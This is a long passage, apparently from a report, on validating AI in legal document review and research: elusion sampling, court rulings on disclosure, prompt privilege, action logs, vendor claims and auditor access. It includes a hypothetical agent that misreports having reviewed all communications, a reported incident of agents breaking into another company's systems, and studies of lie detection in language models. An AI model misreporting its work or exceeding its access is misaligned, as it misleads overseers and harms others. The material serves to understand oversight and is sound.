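Another sample of the same size might have contained 10 relevant documents or 20. At 95% confidence, the agent missed between about 500 and 1,500 relevant documents, which puts recall between 84% and 94%. This range treats the count of 8,000 as exact, although the lawyers who made it may have made mistakes too.

Sampling is much cheaper than reading everything. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a case in which handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. At that average, the sample would cost about $3,700, compared with about $220,000 for reading all 90,000 discarded documents.

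A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. Suppose the collection had held only 1,000 relevant documents, and the agent had found 100 of them. The 900 it missed would still be 1% of the discarded documents, but recall would be 10%. Lawyers need both figures, and need to know who judged the sample. If the reviewers assume that only letters and emails can be relevant, they will repeat the agent's mistake by marking every chat message in the sample irrelevant, and the estimated elusion rate will be too low.

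Even a well-judged sample is unlikely to include one particular document. If a single discarded message would decide the case, the chance that it is in the sample of 1,500 is 1,500/90,000, or 1.7%. The lawyers would need to read 45,000 documents for a 50% chance of finding it. They also can't tell from a recall of 90% whether the message is among the missing 900. An agent probably drops oddly worded and informal documents more often than formal letters, and people sometimes write their most revealing remarks informally.

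Sampling is much better at catching mistakes that the agent repeats. Suppose 300 of the 900 missed documents are chat messages from one folder that the agent skipped. The sample would contain five of them on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A lawyer who sees one can order a search of the whole folder, which may also find the decisive message. So the lawyers should look at what the 15 relevant documents have in common as well as counting them.

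### Must a party show its opponent how it searched?

American courts have argued for more than a decade about how much of this work a party must reveal. In discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, but the side doing the searching does not always want to find everything. The buyer's lawyers have good reason to look for the plant manager's message, which helps their client, but less reason to look for an email in which a director admits that nobody sent notice. The supplier wants that email but can't search the buyer's files.

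Early TAR software learned from a set of documents, called the training set or seed set, that lawyers had labelled as relevant or not. The software then sorted the rest accordingly, so one wrong label could affect thousands of other documents. Requesting parties therefore asked to see the training documents, including those labelled irrelevant, and the software's settings. Producing parties answered that they owed their opponents only relevant documents and that the labels revealed their lawyers' thinking. They preferred to show by sampling that the result was good.

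Peck (2012), a federal magistrate in New York, was the first judge to approve such software, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*. According to the law firm Steptoe, he did not have to decide whether a party must reveal its training documents, because the defendant had volunteered all but the privileged ones. Peck recommended that lawyers in later cases "at least discuss, if not agree to, such transparency". Other courts also favoured openness. In one case, experts from both sides labelled the seed set together, and in another the judge said he "expects full openness in the matter".

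Peck returned to the question three years later in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* (2015) and again left it open. *Magistrate Judge Peck Addresses TAR, Provides Insight on Important Issues* includes a quotation saying it was by then "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use TAR. But the parties had again agreed to share documents, this time all the non-privileged ones in the control sets, which lawyers label by hand to measure how well the software performs. Peck stressed that the protocol was the parties' agreement and not his order.

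In a passage that Mondaq quotes, he also pointed to other ways of checking a review, such as looking for gaps in the production and sampling the documents categorized as not relevant. Newer software had also weakened the case for revealing the seed set. In continuous active learning, the software keeps learning from each document a reviewer labels, so the first few documents matter much less, as Peck's *Opinion & Order* (2015) noted.

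*Hyles v. City of New York* (2016) left the choice of review method to the party producing the documents. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes the case as the last in Peck's trilogy. A requesting party that cannot choose the method has more reason to want evidence of how well it worked.

Later orders have mostly concerned this evidence. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software vendor Relativity, list several. In 2018 a federal court in Illinois described how an elusion test could show whether a production was adequate. In 2023 another Illinois order, in a case against the pharmacy chain Walgreens, included a worksheet for estimating how many documents a review had missed and how much they mattered. In 2024 a California court made the parties in litigation against Uber disclose recall but set no minimum.

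Weiner and Backhouse (2019) objected to making such orders the norm. They criticized the protocol in an antitrust case about chicken prices, under which the opposing party helped validate the results. They argued that neither the rules nor professional guidance requires this much openness, and that it isn't best practice.

Parties can disagree just as much about the details of sampling. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), they disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion, according to the law firm Sidley. The plaintiffs also proposed 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, while the defendants proposed 95% with a margin of five. The usual formula gives a sample of about 3,400 documents for the plaintiffs' proposal and about 385 for the defendants'.

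The producing parties have the better argument on training documents. A sample measures the search's result, whatever caused it, and even a flawless training set does not guarantee good recall. But a sample is less convincing when the producing party's own lawyers judge it, since they may apply the same narrow idea of relevance that spoiled the search. The supplier's lawyers could check for this by reading the buyer's 1,500 sampled documents. But the buyer judged 1,485 of them irrelevant, and producing parties have objected from the start to handing over irrelevant documents.

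### Two generative AI reviews in California

At the end of 2025, no court had yet approved generative AI for document review as *Da Silva Moore* had approved TAR, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights*. The new tools need no training documents, because a lawyer describes in a prompt what counts as relevant and the model checks each document against that description. Relativity's aiR for Review returns a recommendation for each document, with a reason and quotations from the text. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compares aiR's relevance decisions with those of human reviewers and reports recall of 89% and precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant) of 85%. These figures measure agreement with the reviewers, who also make mistakes.

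The first federal ruling came in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case that subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service brought in California. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 search strings and then have aiR decide which of the remaining 204,444 documents were relevant. People would check samples from each category.

The plaintiffs did not object to letting aiR make the final decisions. They asked Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the search strings, have aiR run on the complete files of all 19 employees involved, and make LinkedIn reveal its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the results. She refused all three requests in an order she signed on 30 June 2026. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), Peck, now a lawyer in private practice, sees the decision as an extension of his own from 2012.

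*Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) gives the judge's two reasons for refusing the plaintiffs' request for the performance figures. First, the existing order on electronic documents only required LinkedIn to disclose that it intended to use TAR, which it had done. Second, the plaintiffs had not identified a "specific deficiency" in LinkedIn's production, so their request amounted to "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side had searched. Courts disfavour such inquiries because they rarely bear on the merits of the case.

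The trouble with the second reason is that elusion figures are one of the best ways to discover a deficiency, and only the producing party can calculate them. ComplexDiscovery suggests that requesting parties look for other signs, such as employees whose documents are missing, incomplete email threads, and documents they have from another source that the production lacks. The supplier could check whether the buyer's production includes every email the two companies exchanged, but this would not reveal the director's admission, which never left the buyer's company.

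LinkedIn might have been able to provide the figures with little extra work, since it was already having people review samples from each category, presumably including the documents aiR had rejected. The rule is probably meant more to prevent arguments about whether the figures were good enough than to save the expense of calculating them. The decision does not bind other courts, because it is a magistrate judge's ruling on one set of facts.

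Even an elusion test of aiR's choices would have missed any relevant documents that the search strings had already removed. If the strings let through 80% of the relevant documents and the tool then finds 90% of those, overall recall is 72%. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend drawing a single sample from the whole collection when a review combines several methods.

The lawyer's duty to the court still applies when a machine makes the final decisions. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies that it is based on a reasonable inquiry. ComplexDiscovery notes that the rule has never required lawyers to read every document. When nobody reads most of them, a reasonable inquiry consists largely of writing good prompts, sampling the results and keeping records of both.

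About a week after Beeler signed her order, another magistrate judge in the same district approved a protocol for electronically stored information (ESI) that required far more disclosure. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, authors accuse an AI chip maker of training its language models on pirated books. The parties negotiated the protocol's terms themselves, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). The table compares what the requesting side learns in the two cases.

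| | *Schulte v. LinkedIn* | *James v. Cerebras* |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the terms | A judge's ruling on a dispute | The parties' agreement, which a judge approved |
| The AI tool | Name of the tool | Identity, version and hosting of each model |
| Prompts | Not among the plaintiffs' demands | All of them, with any changes within three business days |
| File types the AI cannot handle | Not part of the dispute | A list of them and of how people will review them |
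| Elusion | Nothing, unless the plaintiffs show a specific deficiency | The rate in a sample of discarded documents, which should not exceed 3% |

The *Cerebras* sample must be large enough for 95% confidence with a margin of two percentage points, or about 2,400 documents. Twigger observes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that many TAR reviews use a margin of five points and so need only a sixth as many. The larger sample matters here because the limit is low. If the buyer's lawyers sampled 385 documents and measured an elusion rate of 3%, the agent could have missed between 1,200 and 4,200 documents. A sample of 2,400 would narrow that range to about 2,100 to 3,300.

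A search can also meet the 3% limit with low recall. If 3% of the discarded documents in the buyer's collection were relevant, the agent would have missed 2,700 and found 8,000. Recall would be 8,000/10,700, or 75%, which is within the 70% to 80% range that Twigger describes as generally defensible. But if the agent had found only 1,000 relevant documents and missed 2,700, recall would be 27% at the same 3% elusion rate. The parties in *Cerebras* must also report recall, but they have to discuss and correct the problem only if the elusion rate is above 3%.

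Twigger, who has advised on discovery for about 30 years, says she would not have agreed to these terms, which go well beyond what the federal rules require. Her best guess is that Cerebras agreed because its lawyers also defend OpenAI in similar cases, where they had fought over many of the same questions and mostly lost. A detailed agreement may have looked cheaper than another series of disputes. The lesson is in the title of Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), which republishes her company's commentary on *Schulte*.

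### Whether lawyers must disclose their prompts

The argument about transparency is now about prompts rather than training documents. If a buyer's lawyer tells the agent to select "letters and emails about delay", the supplier's lawyers could see from the prompt alone that it excludes chat messages. They could object before the review starts, when the mistake takes almost no work to fix. A good prompt doesn't prove that the model applied it well, though, so the supplier would still want to see results from a sample.

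American law often protects material that lawyers and litigants prepare for a case, known as work product, because it can reveal their strategy. In *Warner*, a litigant without a lawyer kept this protection for AI materials because using an AI tool is not the same as showing the materials to an opponent (Arnold & Porter, 2026). In June 2026 a New York court also gave a litigant's prompts conditional protection as trial preparation, according to Williams.

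Expert witnesses have less protection because the other side is entitled to examine their methods. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* describes *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* (May 2026), in which an expert and her research assistant used generative AI to narrow down a large set of documents before she analysed them. A federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered disclosure of the prompts. According to Spencer Fane's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts*, he saw no difference in principle between prompts and the formulas or code that experts routinely disclose. At the time of that report, the order was on hold while a higher judge considered an objection.

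In a comment in Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, Peck says he expects courts to order disclosure of the prompts that experts write and those that clients write in the ordinary course of business, but usually not the prompts that lawyers write. If he is right, the buyer's lawyers could keep their review prompts private unless they agreed to disclose them.

It would be odd to apply this to every prompt. LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs its search strings, and a one-line prompt describing which documents to select serves the same purpose. A long prompt explaining which facts would defeat the client's case is much closer to a private memo. Lawyers could separate the two by writing the selection criteria in one document and their views on the case in another. The *Cerebras* parties chose a different compromise. A party may withhold a genuinely proprietary prompt, but must list it and let the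 opposing lawyers inspect it in confidence.

### Legal research and drafting

The memo on notice is harder to test than the selection of documents. The buyer's lawyers could in theory sample the judgments that the agent did not cite, but almost all of them would be irrelevant. If a case-law database holds five million decisions and the agent missed ten that matter, a random sample of 1,500 would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one of the ten. And if the agent overlooked an argument instead of a case, the lawyers have no collection of all possible arguments to sample from.

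Williams gives three reasons why the methods of document review do not carry over to generated text. First, a reviewer can usually decide quickly whether a sampled document is relevant, but judging whether a memo is complete may take as much work as writing it. Second, reviewers can sample a collection because every document faces the same test, but each memo is unique, so a verdict on one does not extend to the next. Third, document review is judged by a rate, and a court may accept a review that misses 5% of the relevant documents. That standard does not suit a brief, where even one invented case is a different kind of failure.

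According to Morgan Lewis' *Ground Truth* (2026), practising lawyers make a similar distinction. They still use the methods of technology-assisted review (TAR) to validate AI that classifies documents, but rely on their professional duties when AI interprets material.

People can measure a tool on many tasks instead of one memo, as Williams recommends. Suppose experienced lawyers write 100 research questions and list the controlling cases for each, and an agent misses at least one controlling case in eight of its 100 answers. Its omission rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%.

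Such a test addresses the first reason fairly well, because the lawyers do the expensive research once and anyone can reuse it. It partly addresses the second, because 100 answers to similar questions give some evidence about the next one, even though no single memo represents the others.

Test results are more informative when the next question closely resembles the test. Lawyers can sample discarded documents from the collection they are working on, whereas a public test uses other people's cases. Williams points out that results can change with the task, the length of the material, the jurisdiction and the version of the tool. A test's answers also go out of date when courts overrule cases, and lawyers may disagree about what belongs on the list. He therefore wants software that lets firms and legal aid organizations run standard tests on their own files.

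A firm could build such a test from cases it has already finished. It would give the agent the legal question from each case and check whether the agent finds the authorities the judge relied on. The agent must not have access to the judge's decision, or it could copy the authorities from it. The decision may also be in the model's training data, so recent cases are safer. Forty cases would give only a rough estimate, but the questions would resemble the firm's own work.

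The third reason is the hardest to answer. Knowing that 8% of memos have omissions, the buyer's lawyers still can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Document review has the same problem, because lawyers who measure an elusion rate of 1% still don't know whether the decisive email is among the 900 missing documents. The two tasks differ here mainly in what the law allows. The federal rules limit discovery to what is proportionate to the case, so some missed documents are acceptable. The court rules on AI make no similar allowance for missed controlling cases.

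An error rate still helps lawyers decide how much more searching to do. If the agent misses a controlling case 8% of the time and a colleague's separate search misses it 10% of the time, both will miss it only 0.8% of the time, provided their mistakes are unrelated. In practice the mistakes are partly related, since both searches will tend to find famous cases and miss obscure ones. The colleague could reduce this overlap by searching differently, for example by using a citator to list later decisions that cite the leading case on notice clauses. That takes much less time than rewriting the memo.

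Overlap can also give a rough idea of how many cases both searches missed. If the agent finds 12 relevant cases and the colleague finds 10, with eight on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/8, or 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is still missing. With numbers this small, the result is only a hint to keep looking.

Some omissions show up only across many pieces of work. Martin (2025), in *When AI agents act without understanding*, imagines a law firm whose agent drafts hundreds of briefs over three months, ignoring the case law of certain jurisdictions, before a junior lawyer notices by accident. The firm could have found the fault by counting the cited cases by jurisdiction every month. One brief without a case from a particular state proves nothing, but hundreds would be hard to explain. Martin also warns that a record of an agent's steps doesn't show what it missed.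 To notice a missing source, the firm would need to compare that record with a list of everything the agent could have searched.

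## What a legal AI tool can disclose

Lawyers cannot tell from a memo what steps an AI agent took or which sources it could have searched. They can see this information only if the software's vendor chose to record and show it.

People who call for transparent AI often mean different things by it. Filevine, a legal software company, recommends "reasoning logs" in *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (National Law Review, 2026). It first describes these as a trail of every action an agent took, and a few lines later as a "logged chain of reasoning". A list of actions and an explanation of them are different kinds of evidence, and a tool can supply either without the other.

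### Seven kinds of disclosure

Lawyers who check a memo mostly use links from each claim to its source passage. These links help them catch invented cases, misquotations and misreadings, such as the internal email that the agent mistook for notice. Links are easy for the vendor to add because a tool with retrieval already has the passage. They fail when the passage supports only half of the sentence and the lawyer reads only the highlighted words. They also don't help with omissions, since a claim missing from the memo has no link.

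Search scope means what the tool looked through. For the 100,000 documents, a useful statement might list 100,000 files supplied, 2,400 unreadable, 9,000 excluded by a date filter and 88,600 processed. The buyer's lawyers would then know that they need to read the scanned letters themselves and question the date filter. For case law, the statement would list the courts and years that the database covers. Software counts files anyway, so the main drawback for the vendor is having to admit to gaps. The statement can mislead if it counts a scan as processed when the software extracted only half the words.

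A supervising lawyer can use an action log to find a folder the agent skipped or an email it sent without permission. A court might later want the log for the same reasons. Logs take up storage and contain client confidences, and a log that omits some actions can still look complete. A tool's stated reasoning is easy to provide and may suggest where to look, but it can differ from the process that produced the answer.

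Error rates matter most to a firm that is choosing a tool or deciding how much to check. Vendors should report them separately for each task, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a vendor tests its tool on 900 questions about one state's law and 100 about the law of several states. The tool gets 2% of the first group wrong and 40% of the second. The overall error rate is 5.8%, but a lawyer with a question about several states faces a risk about seven times as high. Such tests are expensive because experienced lawyers have to write the questions and mark the answers.

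A firm that has tested a tool needs to know when the vendor changes it, so it can repeat the test. In *From Chat to Work*, Dickason (2026), chief technology officer of LexisNexis, argues that the choice of model matters less than how well a platform understands legal work. He thinks a good platform should use whichever model suits the task. Switching models may well produce better answers, but a firm could test one model in March and unknowingly rely on another in April. Vendors readily announce new features, as Thomson Reuters (2026) did in September with Westlaw Brief Builder, which drafts briefs. A firm would learn more from a notice with the names of the old and new models and their scores on the same test.

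The last kind of disclosure is access to the model's internals, meaning the numbers it learned in training and the values it computes while producing an answer. Auditors could use this access to look for faults that do not appear in the model's ordinary answers. It is hard to provide safely, and it would not help a lawyer check a memo.

### An action log for the notice dispute

Suppose the buyer's lawyers ask the agent whether it looked at the chat messages, and it replies that it reviewed all the company's communications about the delay. The software's log of that run has three entries.

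| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Search emails and letters for "notice", "delay" or "late" | 4,000 documents |
| 10:05 | Open the 900 highest-ranked documents | 888 opened, 12 unreadable |
| 10:41 | Save the selection | 60 documents |

The log contradicts the reply, because the only search covered emails and letters. It also shows that the agent never opened 3,100 of the documents its search returned, which the lawyers had not thought to ask about. They can now search the chat messages and read a sample of the 3,100 unopened documents.

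The log is better evidence than the model's reply because the software that ran the search also wrote the first entry, and would have written the same entry whatever the model claimed afterwards. The model composed its reply only when the lawyers asked, and might have answered differently if they had worded the question differently. A leading question does not change a log, though logs can still be wrong, for example if a programming error drops some entries.

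No log can show why an AI tool judged a document relevant or irrelevant. Suppose a fuller log lists the "Thursday lunch" email among the 888 documents that the agent opened. The email is not among the 60 it saved, so the lawyers know that the agent rejected it. The software can record that the model received the email's text and returned "irrelevant". It might also record a relevance score of 0.3 against a cut-off of 0.5, but not which words lowered the score. The reasons that Relativity's aiR gives with its verdicts are still stated reasoning, and logging them makes them no more reliable.

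The value of a log also depends on its settings. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) examines this in invented tutorials, in which a student defends a claim and a tutor attacks it. The student points out that engineers decide what a log contains long before any dispute, usually with cost, speed and software faults in mind. They choose whether to record a search's terms and results or only that it took place, how long to keep the entries, whether to store prompts in full, and whether to note the model's version. They may also record only a sample of requests, such as one in 100.

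Sampling is a sensible way to monitor a busy service, but a sampled log cannot show what the agent did not do. If the log holds a random 1% of actions and the agent searched the chat messages once, there is a 99% chance that the search is missing from the log. The student concludes that a missing entry is evidence only if something other than the log establishes that the software would have recorded the action, but knows of no court decision that adopts this rule. To establish that the software records such searches, the buyer's lawyers could run several test searches of the chat messages and check whether all of them appear in the log.

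It also matters which software keeps the record. A contributor to Legal Reader, who helps organizations adopt AI, proposes that the system accepting an agent's action, rather than the agent, issue an "action receipt". If an agent moves a file, for example, the document-management system would issue the receipt. It would record the matter, the person who authorized the work, the agent, the data the agent accessed, the change it proposed, the agent's permission and when it expires, any human approval, and the result.

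In the contributor's example, an agent puts a document in a shared folder and schedules a message to outside counsel. The associate closes the session, and the work looks complete in the chat history, but the queued message later shares the wrong file. A receipt would have shown the pending message before it was sent. A firm can test its controls by giving an agent several harmless tasks, withdrawing its permission and checking whether any of the tasks still run. Receipts are more useful against unauthorized actions than against omissions, because no system can issue a receipt for a search that never took place.

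### What vendors disclose now

Vendors' own pages describe many of the things their tools disclose, mostly links and citation checks. Colbert (2026), in *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It*, lists the features of CoCounsel Legal, the Thomson Reuters product whose litigation side she heads. The product shows its research steps as they happen. Since February 2026, a Verify function has shown each assertion in a research report beside the relevant source passages. A "citation ledger" tracks every source and, she claims, confirms that the AI "actually read and reviewed" it. Software can confirm that a judgment's text was given to the model, but not that the model interpreted it correctly.

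Thomson Reuters also advertises "research logs" in *How trustworthy content transforms legal deep research*. Colbert gives no error rates. Yet in *What true deep research looks like*, the company criticizes competitors with new citators for not publishing which jurisdictions they cover or how they measure accuracy.

Dickason of LexisNexis describes Shepard's Verify, which checks every citation in an uploaded brief. It reports whether each cited case exists, whether it is still valid and how later courts have treated it. These checks are useful, but Dickason does not mention any way to see what a search left out, and he gives no error rates.

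Harvey lets a firm's administrators export what users asked and what the tool answered. Harvey's *History Exports* suggests using these records to review exact prompts, outputs and sources for an internal audit. The fields in *Get Query History* include the user, time, question, response, names of associated documents and number of documents uploaded. No field shows which documents the tool disregarded or could not read, or why. The buyer's lawyers could use such an export to confirm how many documents they had uploaded, but not how many the agent had read. Harvey also keeps separate logs of events such as logins and downloads, according to *Audit Logs*.

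Anthropic's records come closest to an action log. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, Enterprise customers can retrieve a transcript of each session with Cowork, an agent that reads files and uses other programs. The transcript includes prompts, responses and the agent's calls to web tools and connected services. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a second feed that records which model handled each request, any errors, and whether a person approved each action or the agent took it under existing permissions. For contracts, Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* claims that every answer in a table comparing agreements links to the exact passage it came from.

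The session transcripts are still in beta and exclude sessions that customers run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Two firms using the same Anthropic model could therefore have very different records of its work. Engadget knew of no independent audit of Google's newer legal product.

### From "hallucination-free" to "trust but verify"

Some lawyers rely on what vendors tell them about errors. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (LLRX, 2026), by Charlotin, who keeps the database of hallucination cases, opens with the confession of a lawyer who had been wary of AI. The lawyer began drafting with a program called Eve after its vendor said in training sessions that the program had safeguards to minimize hallucinations. Charlotin suspected that vendors had once promised tools that never hallucinate and then quietly dropped the promise, so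 he compared archived versions of their websites with current ones.

In spring 2024, LexisNexis published a blog post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". It has since changed the page to promise "Trustworthy" citations and removed the opening paragraph, but the web address still contains the old wording. A lawyer quoted that paragraph to an American court to justify relying on the tool, and was ultimately fined $3,500.

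According to the post, LexisNexis promised only that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations, not that the tool would be perfect. This was a narrower promise than the post's title. A link to a real case could satisfy it even if the case did not support the sentence it followed. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025), the study behind the old 17% to 33% figure, criticized marketing materials for often leaving "hallucination" undefined and offering no empirical evidence.

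Other vendors' claims about accuracy varied. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had claimed that CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, but in the same article told lawyers to check the sources. The research company vLex said its tool would reference only real cases and later switched to the slogan "trust but verify". Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey had ever promised perfection, and Harvey published a benchmark on hallucinations in October 2024.

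He concluded that the main vendors had been more cautious than he expected, though most had overclaimed and then backtracked, at least implicitly. He looked only at written marketing on the web, and he thinks sales and training staff were probably more optimistic. The lawyer who used Eve got those assurances in training sessions, which a web archive wouldn't capture. The new slogans are more honest than the old ones, but a lawyer still can't learn from "trust but verify" how often the tool is wrong.

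### Raworth's case for checkable design

In *Legal AI vendors should share the verification burden*, published in Lawyers Weekly in August, Raworth (2026) argues that vendors should answer for whether lawyers can realistically check their products' work. Lawyers would remain responsible for what they file. But if a product hides the limits of its search and leaves the lawyer to reopen the whole record, he writes, the vendor has merely shifted the burden of verification to its customer. He cites a 2026 survey of 850 senior legal professionals, 67% of whom worried that this burden could outweigh the time AI saves.

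He regards links to sources as the minimum. He also wants the tool to show which documents the lawyers supplied, which it processed, which it excluded and what expected material it did not find. It should keep conflicts between documents visible. If it cannot read a file, it should block the work, warn the lawyer or pass the problem to someone, and the warning should stay attached to the result. Any automatic check should be able to reach a different answer from the original, and it is doubtful that a model can do this when it checks its own work.

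Reporting missing material is the hardest demand to meet, because the software has to infer that a document should exist. It can sometimes do this from references in other documents. An email from the plant manager might begin "as I said in my message on Tuesday" when the collection has no message from Tuesday, or a contract might refer to a schedule that nobody uploaded. But if no surviving document mentions the chat message, the tool can't infer that it existed.

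Raworth proposes testing a product on a closed matter that the firm knows well, without telling the vendor about the known gaps and conflicts. The firm would measure what the tool found and missed, and how long the lawyers took to produce work they were willing to use. That total time is a better measure than drafting speed, because a tool that drafts a memo in five minutes but needs six hours of checking is slower than one that takes an hour and needs three hours of checking.

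Raworth has a commercial interest in this argument because he co-founded Mary Technology, which sells software for organizing the facts of a case and advertises that it "keeps contradictions and gaps visible", much as he says products should. He may still be right, and his own company could fail the test he proposes as easily as a rival could. But he is vague about what accountability would mean for vendors. He asks them to stand behind their designs but doesn't mention refunds, damages or regulation, so a vendor could agree with him without taking on any risk.

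### Objections to more disclosure

Logs of legal work contain a lot of confidential information. Harvey warns that its exports bypass ethical walls, the barriers that stop some lawyers in a firm from seeing another client's files, usually because of a conflict of interest. An administrator who exports the history to investigate one case could therefore expose confidential information from another. A firm can reduce this risk by storing each matter's log with its other files, under the same restrictions, but someone has to separate the entries by matter first.

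An opponent might also demand the log in litigation, which gives firms a reason to keep as little as possible. But ComplexDiscovery's tutorials suggest that a fuller log could help firms defend claims of privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. A party that withholds a document as privileged has to describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a judge held that about 31 documents a defendant had made with a consumer AI assistant were not privileged, partly because the assistant's terms allowed disclosure to third parties. A firm that cannot tell which outside services its agent contacted may be unable to show that its client's information stayed confidential.

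Nobody will read every log entry an agent generates on a large case. In the notice dispute, opening the documents alone could produce 900 entries. But software can compare the files opened with the files supplied and summarize the difference in one line, such as "chat messages: 0 of 6,200 opened". That line should appear on the memo itself. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source link, so a warning inside a log would probably go unseen.

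Publishing error rates gives vendors a reason to improve the score instead of the tool. BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis” in the field* describes a study of LM Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model before release. They also accused the site of letting large developers withdraw poor scores. LM Arena denied treating developers unfairly and said the paper, which had not yet been peer-reviewed, contained factual errors.

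Picking the best of many versions can inflate a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose a vendor has 27 versions of a research tool, each of which would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, their scores would vary by luck, and the highest would average about 88% if their errors were unrelated. "The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that LM Arena limit the number of private versions and ban the withdrawal of scores. Vals AI's legal benchmark has a similar weakness because it lets vendors withdraw before publication. A firm that tests a tool on its own closed cases avoids the problem because the vendor never sees the questions beforehand.

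Disclosure can also make lawyers less careful. A tick beside a citation may mean only that the case exists and no court has overturned it, but a hurried lawyer could think it means the case supports the argument. Records of human approval carry a similar risk. ComplexDiscovery's student notes that a log with the approver's name but not the time spent can prove that someone approved a step, but not that they considered it. Clear labels help, such as "this case exists; nobody has checked that it supports this sentence". Since explanations can make wrong answers more convincing, vendors would also do better to show the source passage first and the model's explanation only on request.

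Vendors worry that rivals could copy what they disclose, but the risk is small for most of these records. A log of searches through the buyer's own documents reveals little about how a product works, and an error rate almost nothing. The trade-secret objection becomes serious when outsiders want to inspect the model.

### Access for outside auditors

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for letting auditors look inside AI systems. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals and retrain it. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

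Casper and colleagues argue that a system has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by asking questions, so auditors have to guess which questions will reveal a fault. Auditors with only this "black-box" access also cannot test parts of the system separately, such as a filter that removes some outputs. And a developer who knows the test can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying problem. When lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and lists its advantages: anyone can query a system repeatedly, and the answers reflect how it would behave in practice.

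In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the audited model's internals. The value of access depended on the task. More queries and larger networks helped more than access did in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. But access was essential for detecting that a developer had replaced a model's real response with its response to another input. Auditors given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at this second task.

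The third task was to detect lies by language models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90. With access to one layer, they scored 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and 0.92 with only 100. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. But the detectors did not generalize well. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds.

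These results suggest that an auditor could measure how often a legal tool omits a controlling case with little access to its internals. The auditor should need many good questions, but anyone who has the right answer can see the omission in the output. Access would matter more for checking whether a model's account of its work was deceptive, and even then a detector might miss unfamiliar kinds of deception. Evaluators of general AI systems have the same problem. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the settings tested.

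Developers of the largest models have become only slightly more open since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often still get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, although government institutes in the United States and Britain have had deeper access in some tests. One reason for caution is that deeper access makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests reducing that risk by keeping the model on the developer's servers or having evaluators work on site.

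Working on site doesn't guarantee independence. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

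In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has previously worked with decide what to publish. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports.

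Neither a law firm nor a vendor that licenses its model from another company has much influence over these negotiations. The vendor could still give auditors outside-the-box access to its own part of the product. In the notice dispute, the auditors could examine how the vendor's software handles scanned letters, which files its filters exclude and what its log leaves out.

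## What the law requires of the tools

In most places no law requires a vendor to let auditors examine its software, or to tell the lawyers who use its agent what the agent searched and how often it fails. The closest laws cover AI systems for judges, machine output that a party offers as evidence, automated decisions about people, false advertising, defective products and law firms themselves. Several compel disclosure, but mostly to a court, a regulator or another company, so the lawyer who has to check the agent's memo would see little of it.

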